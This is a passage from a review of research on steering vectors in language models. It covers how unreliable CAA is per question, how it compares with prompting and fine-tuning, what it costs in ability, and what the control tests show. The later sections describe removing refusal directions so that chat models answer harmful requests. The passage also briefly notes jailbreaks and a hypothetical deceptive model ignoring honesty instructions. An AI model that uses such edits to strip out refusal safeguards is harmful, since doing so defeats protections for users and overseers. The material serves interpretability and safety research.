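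The slopes varied widely between questions on every behaviour, and some were negative. On several datasets, steering moved the answers to almost half of the questions the wrong way. Corrigibility, the behaviour CAA steered best in the original paper, also did comparatively well here, and most of its questions had similar, fairly high slopes. For myopia, the slopes formed two clusters. Tan and colleagues found that on some datasets with two clusters, one cluster had negative slopes.

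The choice of layer doesn't seem to be the cause. When the team repeated the layer search on the worst datasets, the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them.

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) ran CAA on 36 of these datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500. At a multiplier of 1, the vectors lowered the score on about a third of all test questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

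A share of 50% is about what we would expect from a vector unrelated to the behaviour, which would still shift every score a little, roughly half of them downwards. So that share doesn't mean that steering reverses the behaviour. The count also gives tiny and large falls in the score equal weight, though a small fall rarely changes the model's answer. But the negative clusters that Tan's team found can't all be small shifts around zero.

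### The effect of answer letters

Some of the failures come from the test format. In many of the datasets, the answers labelled A and B are "Yes" and "No", so Tan's team randomised the words as well as the letters.

The vectors still worked better for some answer labels than others. On one corrigibility dataset, steering was more effective when the corrigible answer was B. On a dataset about whether the model knows it is a language model, steering was more effective when the matching answer was A. Across datasets, steering towards "Yes" tended to work better than steering towards "No".

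Tan and colleagues found a bias in how much the vector changes the score. This differs from the familiar bias in which a model picks A too often, which affects the score before steering and drops out when researchers measure the change. Suppose the slope is 2 when the desired answer is B and −0.5 when it is A. In a dataset balanced between the two letters, the average slope is 0.75, which looks like a success, yet the vector moves the score in the wrong direction on half of the questions. Balancing the letters therefore doesn't solve the problem.

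The labels accounted for much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others, so there must be other causes.

Some of these failures might disappear outside multiple-choice tests, since ordinary conversation has no answer letters, but so might some of the successes. Tan's team kept to multiple choice because free-form answers are hard to score objectively and earlier work had found that the two formats usually agree. One exception is CAA's sycophancy vector, which lowered the 7B model's multiple-choice score but raised its free-form rating.

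### Changed prompts

A developer would normally compute a vector once and use it with many prompts. To test whether vectors work across prompts, Tan and colleagues added sentences that encouraged or discouraged each behaviour. For a dataset about whether the model thinks humans are watching it, for example, they put "You believe you are being watched by humans" before the question or in the system prompt. They also tried vectors computed with one system prompt on questions where the user's message gave the opposite instruction.

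Vectors that worked well with the original prompt usually worked with the changed ones. The team ranked the datasets by how well steering worked under each prompt. The rank correlation between the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. On average, however, steering was weaker with the changed prompts, especially on Qwen.

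The team also compared each transferred vector with one computed from the new prompt. Transfer tended to be worse when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts, although the correlation was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). If this pattern holds more widely, it is a practical problem, because people mostly want to steer a model when it doesn't already behave as they wish.

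These tests also bear on the linear representation hypothesis. Any smooth function is roughly linear over a small enough range, so a vector that works on prompts like those it came from shows only that the model is roughly linear near those prompts. As Tan's team points out, a vector can work across very different prompts only if its direction means the same thing in all of them. Their results suggest that this is true for some behaviours and at best partly true for others.

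### Does reliability depend on the dataset or the model?

The same datasets tended to steer well on both of Tan's main models. The rank correlation between Llama and Qwen was 0.77 with the original prompts and 0.59 with the changed ones, even though the models differ in size, design and training data. In a smaller comparison that added Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B, the dataset rankings were similar for every pair of models. The team concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

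Each dataset pairs a behaviour with a particular set of questions, so this result doesn't separate the effect of the behaviour from the effect of the questions. Corrigibility might be easy to steer, or the questions about it might be unusually clear.

Braun and colleagues came closer to separating them by keeping the same questions and varying the prompts around them. Each prompt included one or more of three things: an answer letter (as in CAA), an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples of it. This gave seven types of prompt, and the team computed a vector from each.

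All seven prompt types raised the average score, and none was clearly the best. Depending on the type, between 29% and 43% of test questions moved the wrong way. Vectors made from the same questions but different prompt types were often quite different. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

Joschka Braun extended the comparison in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). Braun reports that when steering worked well on a dataset with one prompt type, it generally worked well with the others, with many of the correlations above 0.8. Results for individual questions were much less consistent. For some pairs of prompt types, the correlation across questions was even negative, so the questions that one vector moved furthest in the right direction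 tended to be the ones on which the other worked worst.

The dataset therefore largely determines how often steering fails, but the vector helps determine which questions it fails on. So it is unlikely that every dataset contains a fixed set of bad questions that someone could remove. However, Braun tested every vector on questions in CAA's own format, which may have favoured the vectors that came from that format.

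More data is unlikely to help much either. On most datasets, a steering vector computed from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. Even a precisely estimated mean difference may be the wrong edit for a particular question.

The claim that the dataset matters more than the model rests on only a few models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested many more, up to 36 from 14 families, and found large differences between them. But they didn't test ActAdd or CAA, so their results bear on those methods only by analogy. They tested three others:

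- DoLa changes the model's next-word probabilities by comparing the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. It adds no vector at all.
- Function vectors add up the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that contain examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite. The user then adds the total to the model's activations when it does the task without examples.
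- Task vectors replace an activation with one from a prompt that contains examples.

DoLa improved the original Llama 7B's accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA from 26% to 32%. Of the nine other models, only Pythia improved, and three got worse. For the other two methods, the team counted how often the vector recovered at least 90% of the accuracy the model reached with five examples in the prompt. Task vectors did so in 35% of model-task combinations. Function vectors did so in 20% with the default settings and 52% after an extensive search for better ones.

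Function vectors are the closest of the three to CAA, since they also add an average to the activations. But the best layer for function and task vectors varied widely between models and tasks, whereas Tan's team found that, within each model, one layer suited nearly all behaviours for CAA. Da Silva and colleagues give good reason to test CAA on more models before trusting it on a new one, but we can't infer CAA's failure rates from the ones they report.

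### Can we predict the failures?

Braun and colleagues looked for signs in the activations that a vector would be unreliable, and found two.

One is how well the individual contrast pairs agree. Suppose the activation differences from two pairs are (4, 3) and (3, 4). Their average is (3.5, 3.5), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with that average. If the differences are instead (1, 5) and (1, −5), the large second entries cancel and the average is (1, 0). Each difference then has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with the average.

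Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. The thesis also shows the cancellation directly, since a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector on the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long on the least steerable ones.

Vector length partly explains this relationship, because disagreement makes the average shorter and a shorter vector has less effect at the same multiplier. But shortening a vector doesn't change its direction, so length wouldn't explain why low agreement also goes with more failures.

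The other sign is how well the vector separates the two kinds of answer. Braun and colleagues measured how far each activation extends along the steering direction, and compared the distance between the two groups' averages with the spread within the groups:

*separation = distance between the averages / typical spread within a group*

If the two groups' averages are at −1 and 1, a spread of 0.5 gives a separation of 4 and hardly any overlap, while a spread of 2 gives a separation of 1 and heavy overlap. Steering worked better and more reliably on datasets with good separation. Where the groups overlap, shifting every activation by the same amount can't reliably turn one group into the other.

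Braun also looked for other directions that might separate the two groups better, and found some that left little or no overlap, even on datasets that steered badly. This is only weak evidence that a good direction exists and CAA misses it, because Braun fitted each direction to 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each and checked the separation on the same activations. With so many more entries than examples, a classifier can nearly always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

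When Braun added instructions to the prompts, the activation differences agreed much more closely, but steering became no more reliable. This is likely because the same instruction appears in every pair and contributes much the same difference whatever the question. Agreement can therefore rise without the vector improving, so it is a useful warning sign only when comparing datasets in the same format.

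### Newer models

Braun tested only Llama 2 7B Chat, which was already almost two years old. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (September 2026), Bhattarai and Alhanai repeated this kind of analysis on six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They used 38 datasets: 26 about personas, five about truthfulness and seven about safety.

They measured agreement as Braun did, but measured separation by the signal-to-noise ratio. This is the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total spread of the two groups of activations in all directions, not just along the vector.

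Both signs predicted the average effect. Across the models, the correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 for the signal-to-noise ratio and from 0.63 to 0.82 for agreement. The relationship also held for the truthfulness and safety datasets, so it isn't limited to Anthropic's persona questions. With all six models combined, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so the ratio accounts for a little under 60% of the variation.

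The pair included every layer in the analysis, and the signal-to-noise ratio still predicted steerability after they adjusted for differences between datasets. It may therefore also help a user choose a layer for a given behaviour.

But Bhattarai and Alhanai predicted the slope of the average score, not the share of questions that move the wrong way. The evidence on that share still comes only from Llama 2, and neither study provides a way to tell which individual questions will fail.

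They also ran a simulation that complicates Braun's explanation. Braun argues that CAA is unreliable because it adds the same vector to every activation, which is too simple for behaviours that the model doesn't represent as a single direction. In the simulation, the behaviour always had a single true direction among many irrelevant ones. The signal-to-noise ratio was still low in some runs, and it had a correlation of 0.91 with how close the steering vector was to the true direction.

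Poor separation may mean that the behaviour has no single direction, which would call for a more flexible method, or that it has one but the examples don't bring it out, which would call for better contrast pairs. The results from the seven prompt types give some support to Braun's view, because clearer instructions and examples didn't make steering more reliable. But all the evidence from real models is correlational, as both Braun and the later pair acknowledge.

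### How much do the failures matter?

The best defence of CAA is that several independent teams have reproduced its average effects on larger test sets and other models. On Braun's six most steerable datasets, the vectors raised the score by an average of 2.1 to 3.2, depending on the prompt type. For a model undecided between two answers, a rise of 2.1 would increase the probability of the desired answer from 50% to 89%.

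For some purposes, the average effect of steering is what matters. A company that wants its chatbot to flatter users less often across millions of conversations may accept a few worse replies if many more improve.

Users can also rule out many bad vectors before they steer anything. They can check agreement and separation using only the activations they already recorded to compute the vector, and drop a behaviour that looks unpromising. Testing the vector on a few hundred held-out questions, and scoring each one separately, would then catch many of the remaining problems.

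This defence is weaker when a single failure could do serious harm. Even on the six best datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions. A safeguard that makes dangerous behaviour more likely on one input in ten would be hard to accept, whatever its average effect. Users also can't yet predict which inputs it will fail on.

These figures are for CAA on multiple-choice questions and may not carry over to the other two MATS papers. ActAdd is unlikely to be more reliable than CAA because it uses only a single pair of prompts. The refusal paper's ablation is harder to judge because it removes a different amount from each activation. Braun and colleagues were unsure whether their findings extend to methods that do more than add a constant vector.

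A failure rate of one in three is also hard to interpret unless we know how often the alternatives fail. Prompts can backfire too, as the CAA team's hallucination prompt did on the 13B model.

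## Does steering beat prompting and fine-tuning, and at what cost?

The usual alternative to a steering vector is an instruction in the prompt. Supporters of steering point out that a vector takes minutes to compute, leaves the model's weights unchanged, and, unlike a prompt, has a strength that the user can adjust gradually. Sceptics reply that early comparisons used weak prompts, such as the one-sentence system prompts in the CAA paper, and that steering does worse than a well-written prompt.

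### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared a dozen or so methods on two instruction-tuned Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each of two layers in each model, they took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from lists of features found by sparse autoencoders. (A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to split activations into many rarely active features that are easier to interpret.)

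For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. The team computed a difference-in-means vector from the two sets. For the prompting method, a language model wrote an instruction to put before the user's request. These instructions were longer than a single sentence, and similarly generated prompts in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) averaged 93 tokens.

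The steered model then answered everyday requests, and a judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

*score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)*

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. The overall score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero, as when an answer talks about the bridge but ignores the request.

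The team tried each vector at 14 strengths, picked the best strength on half of the requests and scored it on the other half. Prompts and fine-tuned models had no strength to adjust, and the team tried each only once, so steering had more tuning than prompting.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
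| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (trains small additions to the weights) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains a steering vector) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

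Prompting scored highest on average, followed by fine-tuning. The difference in means, the calculation behind CAA and the refusal direction, scored about a quarter as much as prompting. Prompting improved from about 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the difference in means stayed at 0.24. The prompting result seems reliable, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* got 1.079 on the 9B model with its own prompts.

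Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects whether a text contains a concept, and the ranking was very different from the one for steering. They measured the chance that a method gives a higher score to a text with the concept than to one without it, where guessing would get 0.5. The difference in means did best, at 0.942, while asking a language model got 0.929 and sparse autoencoder features got 0.695. A linear probe detected concepts almost as well as the difference in means (0.940), but its direction was nearly useless for steering, scoring only 0.098.

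There are two reasons not to apply the steering scores directly to CAA. Many of the concepts are words or topics, which are among the easiest things to request in a prompt, whereas CAA targets dispositions such as corrigibility. The positive and negative examples also differ in more than the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive responses, Gemma wrote the negative ones, and the two sets answer different requests. The vector will therefore include some of the difference between the two models' writing, which CAA's matched pairs would have cancelled. The benchmark doesn't measure how much this matters.

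### Steering Gemini

Alex Turner, a co-author of both steering papers, tested steering on Google DeepMind's Gemini models and published the results with Mark Kurzeja in early 2025. CAA had done well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that it didn't carry over to Gemini 1.5, so Turner and Kurzeja trained a vector with BiDPO. This method uses gradient descent to adjust the vector so that adding it makes a desired answer more likely than an undesired one, and subtracting it does the opposite.

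On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vector trained on 256 TruthfulQA questions raised multiple-choice accuracy by 16 percentage points. Putting the same questions in the prompt as worked examples raised it by about 4 points, from 74.6% to 78.8%. LoRA fine-tuning raised it by 17.8 points, and LoRA plus the vector raised it by 19, a difference within the margin of error. For its own application, a team at Google also strongly preferred steered models to models with a system prompt.

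Google then updated the models. The vector still raised the score from 75% to 92.6%, but the worked examples now reached 95% and LoRA did at least as well. Adding the vector to LoRA no longer helped. Steering made the model's free-form answers slightly worse, and the internal team now strongly preferred the system prompt. Turner and Kurzeja ended the project.

The updated models were better at following instructions and learning from examples, so prompting worked better, while the vector hadn't become weaker. In hindsight, the pair thought the first version had been unusually poor at learning from examples, which made steering look better than it was. This fits the AxBench results, where prompting improved with a larger model and the difference in means didn't.

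The experiment also weakened the claim that steering needs much less data. On the updated models, LoRA gained 13 points from only 16 examples. A vector trained on a single example had once gained more than 10 points, but on these models it produced no significant improvement.

The pair came to regard the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA as a poor dataset, so the experiment isn't a clean test of truthfulness. They also found that an apparent improvement on a second test had come from reversed answer labels. But the problems with the data affect the early successes as much as the later failures. Turner called the result "largely negative", said he had lost a bet over it, and credited Ryan Greenblatt, who had been sceptical and had predicted it better than he had. Turner still thinks steering has targeted uses.

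### Can better vectors close the gap?

A constant vector may lose to a prompt because it adds the same change at every token, while a prompt's effect varies from token to token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) took replies a model had written under an instruction and ran the model on them with and without that instruction. They then subtracted the activations to measure what the instruction had changed at each token. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the change was large at some tokens and almost absent at others.

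CAA adds the same amount everywhere. Suppose the instruction matters at only 10 tokens in 100. A vector strong enough to have the right effect on those 10 will also disturb the other 90. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore train a small function to set the strength from the activation at each token:

*steered activation = a + α × λ(a) × z*

Here *a* is the original activation, *z* is the steering vector, α is the overall strength and λ(*a*) is the strength for this token, which can be zero. They report that the method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench and on a test of personas, but don't make the same claim for their third benchmark. The method learns by imitating successful prompts, so it needs a prompt that works at least some of the time. It can replace a good prompt, but is less likely to produce behaviour that no prompt can.

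Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors to make a model favor responses containing a concept over responses without it. This substantially narrowed the gap with prompting on Gemma models from 2B to 27B parameters, but prompting still did better. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled the scores of sparse autoencoders by picking features for their effect on the output instead of for the inputs that activate them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a supervised method to select and label features, and got close to AxBench's LoRA score.

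*From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out that steering has been compared with fine-tuning less often than with prompting. In one of the most recent comparisons with fine-tuning, from *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026), a small trained adjustment called a shift adapter steered Gemma 2 2B almost as well as LoRA across the 500 AxBench concepts.

Nearly all of these improvements involve training or supervised selection. They strengthen the case for steering in general, but not the original case for ActAdd and CAA, which was that a subtraction or an average would be enough.

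### How much ability does steering cost?

The CAA paper tested its vectors on a shortened version of MMLU and found little harm on average. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) instead asked how much steering a user can get if the model may lose only a fixed amount of ability.

Raj used CAA's seven behaviours on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. The procedure for each behaviour has four steps:

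1. Compute CAA vectors from one set of questions, and use a second set to find the layer where steering has the most effect.
2. At that layer, try coefficients from −2 to 2 and measure accuracy on three tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a story).
3. Reject a coefficient if the 95% confidence interval for the change on any test extends below the permitted loss, which is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Of the rest, keep the one that steers most in the desired direction, or don't steer if none helps.
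4. Fix that choice and check both the behaviour and the three abilities on new questions.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 cases for each permitted loss.

| Permitted loss | Cases with any steering | Steering effect held up | Abilities held up | Both held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 |

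For a 5-point loss, Raj gives only the combined result.

With a limit of 1 point, the procedure selected no steering in 32 of the 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 passed both checks on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 cases passed, and a limit of 5 points added only three more. The average steering effect was nearly the same on new questions. Across the 109 distinct settings Raj selected, steering raised the probability of the desired answer by 0.125 on the selection questions and 0.124 on new ones.

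The 1-point limit may make CAA look more harmful than it is. Suppose steering changes 80 answers out of 1,500, 40 from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval for the change still extends about a point below zero. Raj acknowledges that some failures at this limit may come from such uncertainty rather than real damage.

The settings chosen under the 3-point limit also worsened results outside the three protected tests. Accuracy on the maths benchmark GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average. Raj used only 64 of its questions, so just 14 of the 56 individual results clearly show a fall, but an average loss of this size is hard to dismiss. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and stronger steering tended to raise it more. A user who checks a vector only on multiple-choice tests could easily miss both effects.

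Free-form answers were less predictable too. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated them from 0 to 4 without knowing which model or setting had produced them.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behavior that steering both increased and decreased as intended. Steering against hallucination slightly increased it compared with no steering.

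### Does the effect belong to the labelled direction?

A vector labelled "sycophancy" may change a model's sycophancy for reasons unrelated to the label. For example, any large disturbance might make the model less sure of its answers. The standard check is to add a random vector of the same length, as Turner's team did with the anger vector. But two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by very different amounts, so in *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) matched vectors by disruption instead of length.

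They compared a CAA vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3 14B with 960 control vectors. For each vector, they adjusted the coefficient until it changed the model's next-token probabilities by about the same amount on neutral prompts unrelated to sycophancy. They measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and accepted values from 0.09 to 0.11. Because they set the coefficients before testing the vectors on 128 sycophancy questions, they couldn't tune any vector to do well on those questions.

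The controls came in three kinds, with 320 vectors of each:

- **Random directions** can point anywhere. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of them are almost at right angles to the CAA vector.
- **Common directions** are random mixtures of the eight directions in which the activations vary most, found by PCA.
- **Coin-toss directions** use CAA's own contrast pairs, but a coin toss decides whether to swap the positive and negative answer in each pair before averaging.

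The score is the logit of the non-sycophantic answer minus that of the sycophantic one. The CAA vector raised it by 4.23.

| Control | Effect that 95% of controls fell below | Controls that beat CAA | Cosine similarity with CAA above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Common | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Coin-toss | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, 26.5% of CAA's effect, so about a quarter of the apparent success would come from an arbitrary vector that disrupts the model equally. The rest depends on direction, as reversing the CAA vector lowered the score by 3.90.

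However, the direction needn't be very precise. Control vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the CAA vector had 73% of its effect on average. So CAA's advantage over random vectors shows that it found a useful region of the activation space, but not that it found the model's only direction for sycophancy.

CAA narrowly failed the test against the coin-toss controls. After correcting for the three comparisons, the *p*-value was 0.016, and the team had set the threshold at 0.01 in advance. This failure is hard to interpret because the coin toss often leaves much of the original vector in place. If three pairs all have the difference (4, 3) and the coin swaps one of them, the average is (4, 3)/3, which is shorter than the original vector but points in the same direction. Matching the disruption then restores its strength, which makes the control identical to the original vector.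 All four controls that beat CAA had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

Adding more pairs doesn't solve this, because restoring the strength cancels the shrinkage. The problem depends on how much of each pair's difference lies along the average direction. The coin-toss control is therefore least informative when the pairs agree closely, which is also when steering tends to work best. Luo and colleagues recommend that researchers who use the control publish the similarities as well as the *p*-value.

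Raj ran similar controls at each of the 109 selected settings, with 20 vectors of each kind. CAA beat nearly all the random vectors of equal length in 105 settings, nearly all the random vectors with matched disruption in 92, and nearly all the coin-toss vectors in 79. We would expect the lower figure for coin-toss vectors if some of them closely resembled the CAA vector.

Random vectors had almost no effect on average in Raj's study, but they had a quarter of CAA's effect in *SteerCheck*. The difference may come from how the two studies measured effects. Raj steered both towards and away from each behaviour. If any disturbance makes a model less sycophantic, it counts as a gain when steering away from sycophancy and a loss when steering towards it, so the average is near zero. *SteerCheck* measured only the reduction in sycophancy, so the same disturbance would count as a success.

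The team set a separate test for whether the effect held on the questions that responded worst. CAA failed it against all three kinds of control, and on the seventh-worst question the score fell by 1.5. The team doesn't know how sensitive this test is, so the failure doesn't prove that the effect is unspecific. But the combined test can be passed, since a vector for continuing English text in French passed it in both Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

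### Correcting users or just contradicting them

A model can seem less sycophantic because it corrects mistakes or because it disagrees with everyone. To separate the two, Luo's team wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user gets the fact wrong and one in which the user gets it right. They tested Qwen and DeepSeek and scored each in two ways.

In all four cases, steering made the correct answer more likely when the user was wrong, but in three of them it also made the correct answer less likely when the user was right. In those three, steering seems to have made the model more likely to contradict the user rather than more accurate. Testing only prompts where the user was wrong would have missed this.

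Three human raters then read the models' free-form replies to the same facts. When the user was wrong, steering raised the share of DeepSeek's replies that stated the correct fact by 17 percentage points, with no loss when the user was right. Qwen improved by less than 2 points, although it had produced the one good result earlier. The model and the scoring method can thus both determine whether a steering vector appears to work.

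### Where steering still has an advantage

The best evidence that steering beats prompting comes from tests in which a user tries to bring back a concept that the developer is suppressing. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that jailbreaking prompts defeated instructions to avoid a concept but not the steering vectors they had trained. The developer edits the activations directly, so a user's message can't remove the edit the way it can override an instruction.

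Steering also has the advantage of gradual control, but only part of the range of strengths is usable, because in AxBench raising the strength of any vector steadily reduced how well the model followed requests. Steering may also help most where models respond poorly to prompts, as the first version of Gemini 1.5 did, but developers keep improving how well models respond to them. Monitoring with a difference in means requires no steering, and AxBench found this method to be at least as good a detector as asking a language model.

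The forum post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* gives safety researchers another reason to want an alternative to prompts. It argues that a deceptive model might not obey an instruction to be honest, whereas steering could change its behaviour directly. This argument is not a measured result, and the post also notes that CAA needs many examples of the bad behaviour, which a model that misbehaves only on rare, unknown inputs may not provide.

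## Is refusal really a single direction?

The title of the refusal paper by Arditi and colleagues could mean three different things:

- A chat model has a direction whose removal stops it from refusing.
- A chat model has only one such direction.
- The direction represents refusal, as opposed to the model's recognition that a request is harmful.

Arditi's team tested whether a refusal direction exists. They didn't search for others, and they left open what the direction represents. Other researchers have since examined all three questions, mostly on open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

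### Does removing one direction stop refusals?

Other teams have found such directions in models that Arditi's team didn't test. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) computed the difference in means for models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They used it as a baseline for their own method, which stopped refusals by ablation about as well. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed a refusal direction from Ai2's OLMo-3 7B. The model's refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, and its moral judgements hardly changed.

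However, Wollschläger's team found that on many models, especially Qwen 2.5, most candidate vectors caused severe side effects when removed individually. The single-direction claim requires only one good vector per model, but Arditi's method has to find it among the candidates, so its selection step matters more than it may seem.

### Zero need not mean "no refusal"

In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) found that ablation failed altogether on Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. The edited model produced only digits and fragments of words.

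They trace the failure to an assumption about zero. A linear function multiplies its inputs by constants and adds the results, so an input of zero gives zero. An affine function does the same and then adds a constant. Converting kilometres to miles is linear, so 0 km is 0 miles, but converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is affine because it also adds 32, so 0 °C is 32 °F.

Ablation sets the amount along the refusal direction to zero, which makes sense only if zero means that refusal is absent. Marshall and colleagues point out that typical activations are often far from zero, and that nothing guarantees this. They measure refusal from the average harmless request instead. If *a₀* is the average amount along the direction on harmless requests and *a₁* the average on harmful ones, their edit gives

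*amount after the edit = a₀ + α × (a₁ − a₀)*

whatever the amount was before. Setting α to 0 moves every request to the harmless average, and setting it to 1 moves every request to the harmful average.

The table compares the edits on the imaginary model from earlier, in which harmless requests lie at 20 along the direction and harmful ones at 30.

| Edit | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
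| None | 20 | 30 |
| CAA, with the difference subtracted | 10 | 20 |
| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Affine edit, α = 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Affine edit, α = 1 | 30 | 30 |

Ablation pushes the values for both requests far below any this model normally produces. CAA leaves the two values 10 apart, so the same multiplier can make the model refuse one request and answer the other. The affine edit gives both requests the same value, within the model's usual range.

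Marshall and colleagues tested the affine edit on ten models, including Llama 3 70B. With this edit, the recurrent network wrote coherent text again. On Llama 3 8B, changing the edit's strength controlled refusal much more reliably than it did with CAA, though the model still didn't treat harmful and harmless requests identically. On some models, no steering method fully controlled refusal.

The affine account corrects the refusal paper but keeps the single direction, changing only the point from which to measure along it. The model on which ablation failed isn't a transformer, unlike the 13 models in the original study. For those 13, zero was evidently close enough to the average for harmless prompts for ablation to work.

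### Other directions that control refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether a model has more than one refusal direction by using gradient descent to search for others. They started from a random vector and adjusted it towards three goals: removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

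They then optimised several vectors at once, all at right angles to one another, and required every mixture of them to work as well:

*r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero*

Here the *b*s are the vectors and the λs are their weights in the mixture. All such mixtures together form a cone. In two dimensions, with *b₁* = (1, 0) and *b₂* = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither entry is negative. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The team excluded negative weights because reversing a refusal direction weakens refusal, so the vectors in a mixture could otherwise cancel each other's effects.

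Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Even a two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions, so on this evidence there are infinitely many refusal directions.

The optimisation aimed to make every direction in a cone control refusal, but the result only approximates this. The team drew 256 random directions from each cone and measured how often removing each one made the model comply. As the number of dimensions in the cone grew, the least effective directions became much weaker. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, this happened faster in the smaller models. The team suggests that larger models have more room for separate directions, since the 14B model's activations have 5,120 entries and the 1.5B model's have 1,536.

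A cone also doesn't rule out a single underlying direction. Suppose refusal depended only on how far an activation extends along (1, 1). Removing (1, 0) from the activation (1, 1) leaves (0, 1), which extends half as far along (1, 1). Removing (0, 1) instead also leaves half. If losing half is enough to prevent a refusal, both vectors pass the test, although they are at right angles and the model has only one refusal direction. The case against a single direction therefore depends on whether the directions work independently.

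The team first checked whether different directions succeed on different requests. They took several directions from a four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept the most successful one for each request. For comparison, they sampled several replies using a single direction and again kept the best. Using several directions worked better with few attempts, but the advantage disappeared as the number of attempts grew. This is weak evidence that the directions do different things.

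### Why right angles don't guarantee independence

Removing one direction from an activation leaves its components along orthogonal directions unchanged at the layer where the edit is made, but it can change them in later layers.

Suppose an activation is (4, 1), and the next layer adds half of the first entry to the second. The result is (4, 3). If we remove the first axis before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 1), the layer adds 0, and the result is (0, 1). Editing only the first entry has therefore lowered the second entry of the result from 3 to 1.

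Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real models. They found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers, so two directions at right angles can be parts of the same process.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one doesn't change the other's cosine similarity with the model's activations at any layer. The (1, 0) vector in the example above would fail, because removing (1, 1) from the activation would also remove everything along (1, 0).

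The team added a term to the optimisation that penalised breaking this condition. They still found several refusal directions, each independent of the difference in means and of those already found. Each new direction tended to stop fewer refusals than the last, but all did clearly better than random vectors.

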